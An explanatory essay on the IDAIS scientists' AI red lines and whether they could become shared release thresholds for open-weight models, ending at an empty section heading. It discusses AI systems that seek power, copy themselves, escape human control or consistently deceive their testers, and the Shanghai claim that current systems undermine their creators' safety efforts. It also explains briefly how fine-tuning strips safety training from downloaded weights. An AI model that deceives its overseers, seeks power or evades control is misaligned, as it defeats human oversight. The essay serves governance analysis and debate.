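# Chinese and Western scientists' red lines for AI, and whether they could become shared thresholds for releasing model weights

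## Who is talking to whom, and what is a release threshold?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior Chinese and Western computer scientists discuss the dangers of advanced AI and sign joint statements about them. The group met five times between October 2023 and April 2026. In 2024 the signers listed red lines, or things no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In 2026 they asked governments and developers to agree on levels of dangerous ability that would delay a model's release. They especially emphasized open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

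The signers cannot impose any of this. They are mostly private citizens, addressing companies that make money from the technology and two governments that compete over it. Whether a red line ever determines the release of a real model therefore depends largely on people who did not take part in the talks.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks between countries by who takes part. Track-one talks are official talks between governments. Track-two talks bring together people without official positions, such as academics and retired diplomats, to discuss matters that governments decide. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) also describes a mixed form, track 1.5, in which officials and outside experts take part together.

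Track-one talks on AI between the United States and China have been rare. Envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November to start a dialogue. Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, called the attempt "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides had not prepared and arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve. More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

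Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found analysts hopeful about the proposed system but unsure that either side would use it. Earlier hotlines have a patchy record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Xi visited the United States later in the week of Bessent's statement, and the two governments agreed on a dialogue, with the next round due in November, and on a channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state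 news agency, Xinhua.

Unofficial talks went on throughout. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that American and Chinese experts with close government ties held a more detailed exchange in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva meeting. Brookings and CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have held 14 rounds of a track-two dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. The IDAIS scientists met three times between the Geneva talks and the agreement of September 2026.

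R. David Edelman, another former US official and a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, gave several reasons in the Brookings podcast why scientists might agree where officials cannot. People in track two can explore ideas while their governments keep total deniability about the results. A professor can suggest a limit on AI development without committing any government, whereas the other side would hear an offer if a Chinese or American official suggested it. Serving officials also lack the time, Edelman said, to sit through a hundred hours of discussion or write fifty-page studies of each element of a problem. And the talks can survive without mutual trust because they rest on mutual interest. Both governments worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological weapons or hacking.

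Xu and Sun also argue that scientists tend to keep to technical matters such as benchmarks and testing protocols, which makes a conversation less political. In 2024 they complained that most participants in track-two talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, and that few knew the technology well. IDAIS is an exception, since computer scientists started and lead it.

A signature that commits nobody is easy to give, and Edelman conceded that governments can adopt some of what such groups produce or reject it. Agreement among scientists is fair evidence that specialists in the two countries see similar dangers, but much weaker evidence that either government would accept the proposed remedy.

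### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four people started IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who has won both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, has signed its statements since the second meeting.

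The organiser is the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. It began in 2023 as a project housed legally and financially within FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. FAR.AI dates the separation to the second half of 2024 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* and announced its completion in May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two organisations remain close. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's board and signed each of the first four statements. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

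| Meeting | Date | Host | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | The four initiators, with FAR.AI | Global coordination on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and human control |
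| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The "Oxford" meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house some way outside the city, shortly before the British government's first AI Safety Summit. Its exact date is uncertain. IDAIS gives 31 October, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), gives 18–20 October. The later date may be the day the statement came out.

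At several of the meetings, the scientists agreed on a statement and then took it to people with more power. In Beijing, they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In Venice, policymakers joined them, and in Shanghai they again met senior officials and technology executives.

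The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* range from 19 names at the first meeting to 32 at the fourth. Academics, the largest group, include specialists in law and governance as well as computer scientists. Several signers once held public office: Mary Robinson was President of Ireland, Sana Khareghani ran the British government's Office for AI, and Fu Ying was a Chinese vice foreign minister. A few were serving officials when they signed, such as Karine Perset of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator. By Xu and Sun's definitions, their presence moves the meetings slightly towards track 1.5, although no signer listed a US government post.

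The company signers from China held more senior positions than those from the West. The Chinese signers were the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI, a co-founder of StepFun, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The signers from Western companies were Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. No head of a leading Western AI company appears on the four lists, and no signer gave an affiliation with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three of China's most prominent model developers.

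"Chinese and Western" describes these meetings more accurately than "US–China", the label people often use. Bengio and Hinton, the two best-known Western signers, work in Canada. Robert Trager and Toby Ord are at Oxford, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge, and other signers have come from Singapore. The distinction matters politically because a Canadian professor's signature is little evidence of what the US government would accept.

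### What open weights are

A trained AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the model gives useful output, and they then determine how it responds to what a user types. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send questions to the model, while an open-weight developer puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and modify them.

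*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The paper therefore avoids the phrase "open source", which in software implies that the public can see everything. For misuse, the weights matter most, because anyone who has them has the product of the expensive training and can adapt it cheaply.

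Publishing model weights is irreversible because people copy the file and pass it on. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model, block an account or switch the service off. After an open release, it can take down only its own copy. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adapted the models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this as a sign of how hard such terms are to enforce.

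Users can also remove a model's safeguards after the weights are released. Some safeguards, such as identity checks and filters that scan conversations for signs of misuse, run on the developer's servers, so someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Others are part of the model itself, which has learned in training to refuse certain requests. But that learned refusal is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, and a user can change it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

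Most open-weight models are far too weak to worry anyone. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, and some of the ten most popular were about 400 times the size of others. Open weights let researchers study models directly and let people without large budgets build on them, though Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of the economic benefit are scarce and that they infer it partly from work on open-source software. The dispute concerns the most capable models. When Özcan and colleagues wrote, in mid-2025, developers had no common standard for releasing these, so one company could publish weights that another would have judged too dangerous to release.

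### Red lines and thresholds

A *red line* is a capability or behaviour that the signers say no AI system should have or show. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability, measured by tests, that triggers a required action. The action can be mild, such as further testing or tighter security. A *release threshold* is a capability threshold that requires delaying or withholding publication of a model's weights.

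A dairy shows the difference between a red line and a threshold. Everyone agrees that milk should not make people ill. That is a red line, but the manager can't use it to decide whether to sell a particular tank of milk. For that the dairy needs a test, such as a count of bacteria in a sample, and numbers to compare the result with. Suppose that above 10,000 bacteria per millilitre the staff must clean the pipes and test again, and that above 50,000 they must keep the milk in the building. The first number is like a capability threshold and the second is like a release threshold. A careful dairy sets both well below the level at which people fall ill, because a sample can miss something and the dairy needs to act before anyone drinks the milk. A dairy can also recall a bad batch from the shops, whereas an AI developer can't recall model weights after releasing them.

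The scientists have used both ideas. In Venice they proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be about to cross a red line. Models below such a level would need only limited testing, while those above it would need much stronger proof of safety. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by *Noema* editor Nathan Gardels, includes the full recommendation. In London they asked for thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the English text of that statement.

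A red line also restricts developers more than a release threshold does. The Beijing signers wanted to prohibit the development of systems that cross their lines, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Under a release threshold, a developer can still build the model and even offer it to vetted customers from its own servers. But a threshold has to be more precise, because two governments could sign the same red line and still disagree about which test to run, who should run it, what score is too high and how long to delay release.

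## What did the scientists agree between 2023 and 2025?

At Oxford in 2023, the IDAIS scientists asked for red lines without listing any. In Beijing they listed five, and in Venice they worked out how governments might enforce them. In Shanghai they focused on AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Their requests to governments became more detailed over those two years, but they never specified a test or a number for any red line.

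### Oxford, October 2023

According to Tsinghua AIR, more than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023, and only some of them signed the joint statement. IDAIS gives a later date, 31 October, which is the date of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The release includes the statement in English and Chinese.

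The signers feared that advanced models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and pointed out that users could easily bypass the safety filters then in use. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control.

Many of the scientists' proposals were meant to gather information. Anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of ability would have to register it. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents, while outside auditors would examine the leading developers' models and information security. Developers would also have to tell the authorities how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests and after deployment. Even if the model did nothing dangerous, a wrong prediction would show regulators that the developer did not understand its own product.

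The signers wanted a harsher remedy for crossing red lines. The system and every copy of it would be terminated immediately, and governments would cooperate to make sure that they could always do this. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their systems would not cross the lines. The Chinese text is slightly stronger here than the English because it adds that developers must show this to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds much more like a licence. Russell was blunter in the press release, saying that developers that could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

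If an open-weight model crossed a red line, governments would have a duty they could not perform, because nobody can recall the copies. The only way to avoid this would be to check the model before release. The signers asked for checks before deployment, but they did not ask for stricter checks on open models.

### The five red lines of Beijing, March 2024

Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supplied the missing list. The signers called it non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings. Each red line is only a sentence or two long.

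| Red line | What the signers ruled out | What the line restricts | Words left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | An ability | "similar" |
| Power seeking | A system acting to increase its own power and influence unduly | Conduct | "unduly" |
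| Assisting weapon development | A system substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | An effect on other people's abilities | "substantially", "actors" |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An ability | "serious", "equivalent" |
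| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | An ability | "consistently" |

Under the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception, no AI system "should be able to" do the thing in question. This wording is strict, because a model that could copy itself to another computer unaided would cross the replication line even if it never made a copy. The wording also suits decisions about release, because testers can look for an ability before anyone publishes the weights.

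But whether a system is "able" to do something depends on the tools and access it has. A model that can only send text to a user cannot copy itself, but the same model might be able to if it had access to its own weights, a command line and a rented server. The signers did not specify which setup counts. For an open-weight model, it seems right to assume access to such tools, since some of the people who download it will supply whatever it lacks.

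The phrase "explicit human approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. Suppose a researcher tells a model to copy itself and the model does all the work, so it has human approval but no assistance. Read literally, the red line allows copying only with both, so a model that can do this has crossed it. A more lenient reader would say it hasn't, because a person ordered the copy and the model didn't act autonomously. Two laboratories could run the same experiment, get the same result and disagree about whether the model crossed the line.

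The power-seeking line is the only one of the five about what a system does. The signers wrote that no AI system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The word "unduly" implies that some increases are acceptable. For example, an office assistant gains a little power when it gets access to a shared calendar, and so does a trading program when it makes a profit. The signers did not say where acceptable gains end or who would decide.

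A rule about conduct is also harder to apply before release. Testers can put a model in situations that might prompt it to grab power, but good behaviour there doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can keep watching and intervene after release, whereas the first clear evidence of misconduct by an open-weight model might come from a copy that the developer can't reach. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, blurred the distinction between conduct and ability by describing a proposed ban on systems that "can" seek power, which would be a much wider rule.

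Whether a model crosses the weapons line depends partly on who is using it, because applying the line means comparing what people can do with the model and without it. A chemistry student might learn a great deal from a model that would teach a state weapons laboratory nothing, and "actors" could mean either.

"Substantially" is no easier to interpret. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices can complete some step in designing a weapon with an ordinary search engine, and that 10 in 100 can do it with the model. One regulator might say that the model has doubled the danger, and another that it has added five percentage points and 90 of the novices still fail. Both descriptions would be accurate, and the Beijing text gives no reason to prefer either.

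The sentence's reference to the treaties is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI must not help people violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions, or that an AI system must not itself violate them. The first reading makes more sense, because the conventions bind states. It would also make the red line considerably broader, because the conventions cover producing and stockpiling weapons, whereas for weapons of mass destruction in general the signers mentioned only design. FAR.AI's announcement again differs from the text, referring to systems that enable people to build such weapons. Building usually comes after design, so a model could cross the signers' red line but not the version in the announcement.

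The cyberattack line covers only attacks that a system executes "autonomously". If a criminal used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, write the attack and choose the moment, but carried out the final steps personally, the bank could lose a large sum without the model crossing the line. The weapons line doesn't have this gap because it covers helping people. By the London meeting of 2026, the scientists were worried about this kind of human attacker with AI help. The cyberattack line also doesn't define "serious" financial losses. A loss of $200,000 could close a small firm but would matter little to a large bank.

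The deception line protects the other four, because a clean result on a replication or weapons test means little if a model can hide its abilities from testers. The signers limited it to misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines, so a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund doesn't cross it. The line covers a system's "likelihood" of crossing the others as well as its capability, so a model that showed its abilities openly but disguised how it would use them would still be in breach.

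Testing for this is difficult, however, because a model that consistently deceives its examiners, which is what the line prohibits, is the one most likely to pass. Examiners will sooner or later catch a model that deceives them only occasionally. Ordinary tests can therefore show that a system has crossed the deception line, but passing them is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

The signers knew the list needed more work and asked researchers to "operationalize" the red lines, or make them measurable, before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. Loose wording probably made agreement easier. Two dozen people from several countries can accept in two days that no AI should "substantially" help a weapons designer, while a numerical limit might have taken them months. This was a sensible start, but the signatures are evidence only of agreement about which dangers matter, not about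 how much danger is too much.

### How the Beijing signers wanted to enforce the lines

The enforcement plan began with registration, as at Oxford. Each country would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). A compute threshold is useful in practice because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can measure a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. The signers did not suggest a figure for either threshold.

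National regulators would then adopt "globally aligned requirements" to stop systems crossing the lines. To give governments a reason to do so, the signers proposed that access to world markets depend on whether an international audit found that a country's regulations met the global standard. A careful company in a country with lax rules might therefore lose foreign customers, but that would at least give it a motive to press its government for better rules.

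The plan puts the most pressure on companies that sell AI services abroad. Developers that give their weights away have less to lose, although many of them also sell services. The threat of exclusion works only if large markets are willing to shut out suppliers from countries whose laws fail an outside body's review. For the United States and China, this would mean accepting that body's verdict on their own laws.

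The signers also placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with such loosely worded lines. After an inconclusive test, the developer could not go ahead, whereas it could if regulators had to prove that the model was dangerous.

The Beijing statement is less clear about what would count as proof. The signers gave rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples, and these differ greatly in strength. An evaluation shows how a model behaved in the situations tested, while a mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions. One government could accept a modest set of tests and another could demand a proof that no developer could supply, and both could claim to be following the statement.

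### Venice, September 2024

The Venice meeting focused on enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) described institutions that might define the vague terms in those red lines, and made proposals on emergencies, proof of safety and verification. It did not define the terms itself or add any red lines.

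For emergencies, the signers wanted an international body that would bring together each country's AI safety authority and ensure that every country adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires". The English text doesn't define a tripwire, but the official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), uses a phrase that means an early-warning trigger point. Presumably, countries would agree in advance which events would set off a response. Countries would also report incidents and prepare a joint plan for severe ones. The signers wanted states to agree on these preparations whatever their views on how soon advanced AI would arrive.

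Under the safety assurance framework, developers would regularly test their models for dangerous abilities. A model below the early-warning thresholds would need little more. For a model above them, the developer would have to produce a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe, which engineers already use in other fields where failures kill people. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims before deployment, with access to its staff, systems and records. States could also forbid further training or deployment until outside experts had approved the safety case. The wording is more cautious about this approval, which states "could" require, than about the tests and audits, which they "should" require.

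The scientists had also become more sceptical of testing. In Beijing they had listed rigorous evaluations as one way for a developer to prove its case. Six months later, in Venice, they wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model" and cannot guarantee the safety of an advanced system. This makes it harder to turn the red lines into release thresholds, which rely on tests. On that view, a failed test is a good reason to hold a model back, but a developer would need more than a pass to justify releasing it.

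Two versions of the statement differ on how demanding the safety case should be, which may reflect disagreement or second thoughts. In the version Gardels published, possibly a draft, developers should show that their design achieves a low probability of harm. In the text IDAIS released, they should provide a quantitative analysis strong enough to persuade the scientific community, which makes scientists the judges. Neither version gives a figure for an acceptable probability of harm.

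The two versions also set different funding goals. In the version Gardels published, new international funds for safety and verification research would eventually grow to a third of all AI research and development spending. In the IDAIS text, the third became "a significant fraction". At both Oxford and Beijing, the signers had asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

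These funds would pay partly for ways of checking whether promises were kept. At first, governments would be able to check a developer's test results, and whether the safeguards in its safety case were in place, without learning its commercial secrets. Later they might check one another, for example by confirming that a country had declared all its large training runs. The signers mentioned outside audits, logging software, and mechanisms built into AI chips, but described most of this as research still to do. The Beijing plan had depended on an international audit, and in Venice the scientists in effect admitted that the tools for a trustworthy one did not yet exist.

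They also argued that checking models before deployment would never be enough, because advanced systems would interact with users and with one another in ways nobody could foresee. They therefore wanted developers to monitor models in use, with automatic checks that could shut a model down if someone ran it in an environment it was not intended for. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could remove these checks.

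### Shanghai, July 2025

In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some existing AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had placed the dangers largely in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out. Although the chief executive of Concordia AI, Brian Tse, was among the signers, the AI safety organisation noted that much of the content echoed previous statements.

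The Oxford signers had asked for "sufficient human control" in 2023, before the Shanghai statement that Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* presented as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. The demand that developers prove their systems safe was also familiar. IDAIS says it covers rigorous evaluation, red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), and monitoring before and after deployment. The signers also called for research into systems that are "safe by design", so that developers would not have to add safety at the end.

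The scientists' request for global red lines changed in two ways. They now wanted the lines to be verifiable, meaning that an outsider could check whether a system had crossed one, and they wanted an international body to coordinate the standards for checking. The Beijing list falls short of being verifiable, because nobody can check whether a system has gained power "unduly" until someone defines which gains are acceptable.

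They also wanted the lines to be behavioural, covering actions that an AI system must never take. In Beijing only the power-seeking line had taken that form. The change makes some sense for a meeting about deception, because a system's abilities are a poor guide to whether it will turn on its creators. Its "propensity", or what it tends to do when it has the chance, is more relevant. Developers may also find such a rule easier to accept, because they can still build a very capable model as long as it avoids the forbidden actions.

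For open weights, though, a red line on a model's behaviour protects less than one on its abilities. A developer can train a model never to launch a cyberattack, and the model may pass every test of its conduct, but someone who downloads the weights can train that restraint away and keep the ability. A government deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights therefore needs to know what malicious users could make the model do, which is closer to what most of the Beijing lines cover.

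### Open weights in the four statements

The Oxford statement was the only one of the first three to mention open models directly. Its signers wanted the registration duty to extend to models above the capability threshold "including open-source copies and derivatives". Taken literally, this would require anyone who downloaded a sufficiently capable model and ran it at home to register, because the duty covers the use of a model as well as its creation and sale. Anyone who fine-tuned the model and posted the new version would also have to register. But registration only lets a government know that a copy exists. The signers did not ask developers to withhold weights or delay their publication.

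The Beijing text does not mention open weights or open source. The closest passage is about registration, which the signers said should give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". That phrase applies equally to publishing a model's weights and to selling access to a closed model, and nothing in the text shows which the signers had in mind. If they meant publishing weights, they wanted governments to be able to block an open release before the upload.

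They also wanted to prevent "the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies" while keeping the benefits of AI widely available. Proliferation is the usual word for the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, but here it might refer to weights, chips or technical knowledge. Publishing a powerful model's weights spreads both the benefits and the dangers, so the two aims conflict, and the signers gave no rule for choosing between them.

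In Venice the scientists again left out open weights. Their demand for a safety case before deployment could cover an open release, but they did not say whether publishing weights counts as deployment. IDAIS's and Concordia AI's summaries of the Shanghai statement also mention no provision on open weights. Through 2025, the scientists said much about proving that highly capable models are safe, but they did not specifically ask developers to keep the weights private until they met in London in April 2026.

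## Do the scientists want open weights withheld?

At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists asked developers to hold back open-weight models that are very good at hacking, though not necessarily permanently. For biological weapons, they asked open-weight developers only to remove dangerous material from the training data. They set no condition for publishing the weights.

Some scientists and developers oppose even a delay because they believe open weights make AI safer. In September 2026 one of them told the UN Security Council that an open Chinese model had helped his company respond to a cyberattack after closed models refused.

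### A delay for models that can hack

The London signers wrote mainly about malicious people and much less about AI escaping human control. In a footnote to the text that Tsinghua AIR published, they defined "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI and are able to. They argued that AI was lowering the skill these actors needed to do harm and increasing the harm they could do. They expected people with very few resources to have some of a state's hacking abilities within a year.

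The definition leaves out governments, which also hack one another and might use the same models to do it. This omission probably made the statement easier to sign in both China and the West.

The signers' plan for cyberattacks has six parts. Governments would strengthen critical systems such as water and electricity supplies, learn to test models for hacking ability, share warnings with industry, and pay for slow repairs such as modernising old software. Developers would check the identity of people using their most capable hacking models and give trusted defenders early access. Sixth, governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of hacking ability, and any model that reached one would be tested and its release delayed. The signers wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

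They did not say what kind of compact they meant. It could be a treaty, a law in each country, or a contract between a government and a company. The official Chinese translation uses a word for a contract or covenant, which doesn't settle the matter. Whatever its form, a compact would make it harder for a company to abandon its promise when a competitor releases first.

The signers also didn't explicitly ask for the same thresholds in every country. They wrote that governments and developers should set thresholds "jointly", and that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. But each leading country would build its own capacity to test models, and the two could comply with the clause while setting quite different limits. This would be a serious gap for open weights. A criminal in Manchester can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one, so the more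 lenient country would in effect set the limit for everyone.

Reaching a threshold is supposed to trigger testing, but nobody can know that a model has reached a threshold of hacking ability without testing it. The sensible reading is that a quick screening comes first and a fuller examination follows, much as the scientists had proposed in Venice. Whether a model that fails the screening but does well in the examination would still be delayed is less clear. The clause's heading suggests delay only "where warranted", but the sentence below it ties delay to reaching the threshold.

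### What the delay is for

The signers thought delays particularly important for open weights because nobody can undo the release, so a developer has to take its precautions beforehand. They wrote that a delay would create room for "risk evaluation and remediation". In English, "remediation" could mean fixing the model or fixing the software that the model might attack. The Chinese translation uses a phrase that means repairing vulnerabilities, and uses it again for what trusted defenders would do with early access. The delay is therefore at least partly meant to give everyone else time to repair their software.

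A temporary delay in releasing a model's weights could reduce the danger. Suppose a new model turns out to be very good at finding flaws in a program that hospitals use for patient records. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the program's maker use the model to find and fix the flaws. After the hospitals install the update, the developer publishes the weights. The model is as capable as before, but criminals who download it will find fewer flaws to exploit.

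The method works less well for flaws that nobody can repair before the weights are out. Some old equipment never receives updates, and programmers will keep writing new flaws after the release. The signers wrote only that delays are "not necessarily permanent", which allows for a delay that never ends. They didn't say how long a delay should normally last or who would end it. Developers would care about this because a model held back for a year may be obsolete by the time it is released.

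Özcan and colleagues also reject a simple choice between open and closed, but they would require developers to justify each degree of openness by assessing the risks and demonstrating safety. Under the London plan, even a careful developer might have to wait for other companies to fix their software.

### A different request for biology

The signers expected biological misuse to come later than cyberattacks, but thought it could cause mass casualties. They cited controlled studies of *uplift*, or how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. In those studies, AI gave people substantial help with writing virology protocols, beyond what the internet alone provided.

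For closed models, the signers asked for stronger refusals, identity checks and monitoring. They knew that these safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public, so they asked open-weight developers for *pre-training data filtering*. Pre-training is the main stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Filtering first removes hazardous material, such as papers on making a virus spread more easily, so the model never learns it. A user who strips out the model's refusals can then extract less information about such hazards.

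But a user who obtains the missing papers can train the model on them. The signers evidently saw this problem, because they asked governments to help protect the most worrying pathogen data from malicious training. They said filtering "may meaningfully slow proliferation", but did not present it as a lasting solution on its own, and they asked researchers to find out how well it works at the scale of commercial models.

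The biology section sets no release threshold, but one sentence comes close. The signers wrote that until society has better defences, "high-consequence" biological capabilities should be available only to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions. Nobody can limit a public download to such users, so the sentence, taken literally, would keep the weights of any model with those capabilities private. That is stricter than the cyber clause. Yet in the passage on open-weight models, the signers asked only for filtering and further research. Perhaps they assumed that a filtered model would lack the dangerous capabilities and that developers could therefore publish it. Even then, someone would have to test whether the filtering had worked, and the signers did not make publication depend on such a test.

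The two sections may differ for a practical reason. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers. Defences against a new pathogen, such as air filtration, antivirals and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, take much longer to put in place, so a delay of a few months would achieve little. This suggests that a delay for biological risks would have to be long, but it's a poor reason for having no delay, given how much worse the signers thought the harm could be.

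### Missing numbers, judges and red lines

The London statement includes no test, score or length of delay. Its signers wanted thresholds for "frontier" hacking ability, but "frontier", which usually refers to the most capable models, needs a definition. If it means whatever the best current model can do, the rule would stop covering a slightly older level of ability once closed models moved ahead, even though that ability would be just as useful to a criminal. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would cover any open model that reached it, no matter when.

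The signers also did not say who would decide whether a model had crossed a limit, though developers would help set the limits on their own products. They did not repeat the scientists' Venice proposal for an international body. They came closer to naming a decision-maker in the biology section, where they suggested graded oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Public authorities would get early access to the models covered, so that developers would not make the important decisions alone. But the signers did not say what an authority could do if it disliked the results.

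They also left out autonomous replication, the first red line on the Beijing list. Loss of control appears only as one of the "risks ahead", and the phrase "red line" does not appear. Under the London clause, a model that could copy itself to other machines would face a delay only if it also reached a threshold for hacking. The scientists had not withdrawn the Beijing red lines, but they attached a delay to only one of the five dangers.

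### Fu Ying and Bengio in Paris

The signers' reasoning depends on the idea that publishing weights adds to the danger. Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio, who have both signed IDAIS statements, disagreed about this on a panel in Paris in February 2025, around the opening of an international AI summit. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful and cheap open-weight model only weeks earlier.

Fu Ying argued that building AI on open-source foundations was the most effective way to prevent harm, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She said people would have "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", whereas the big companies' secrecy made people nervous. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* adds that she thought open models could be easier to regulate. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals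 misuse the technology, but conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

Fu Ying's argument is familiar from ordinary software. When anyone can read a program's code, more people look for mistakes, and users install the corrections because the mistakes were hurting them. The same reasoning applies well to some problems with AI models. If a model gives bad medical advice or has a hidden bias, outsiders with the weights can study it without the developer's permission, and most users will be glad to have a better version.

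It applies less well to misuse. Someone who wants a model to help with hacking has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Open weights may help researchers find the dangerous ability quickly, but they may still be unable to remove it from copies people have already downloaded. The comparison with software is also incomplete because outsiders can examine a model's weights but can't read them like a program.

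Bengio's side also answers the complaint about secrecy: a developer could give independent auditors full access to a model without releasing it to everybody, as the scientists had recommended in Venice. But someone has to choose the auditors and make the company cooperate. Without a law, a closed developer can decide who inspects the model and what they may publish. Open weights let researchers anywhere, including graduate students, check the company's claims without its permission.

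Fu Ying and Bengio were therefore partly talking about different dangers. Openness helps people find faults that the developer missed or hid, but it also helps people who want to use the model to do harm. Which effect is larger probably depends on how capable the model is. Weak models have little potential for misuse, so the benefits of inspection count for more. The London delay would apply only to the most capable models, where Bengio's worry is most serious.

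### Delangue at the Security Council

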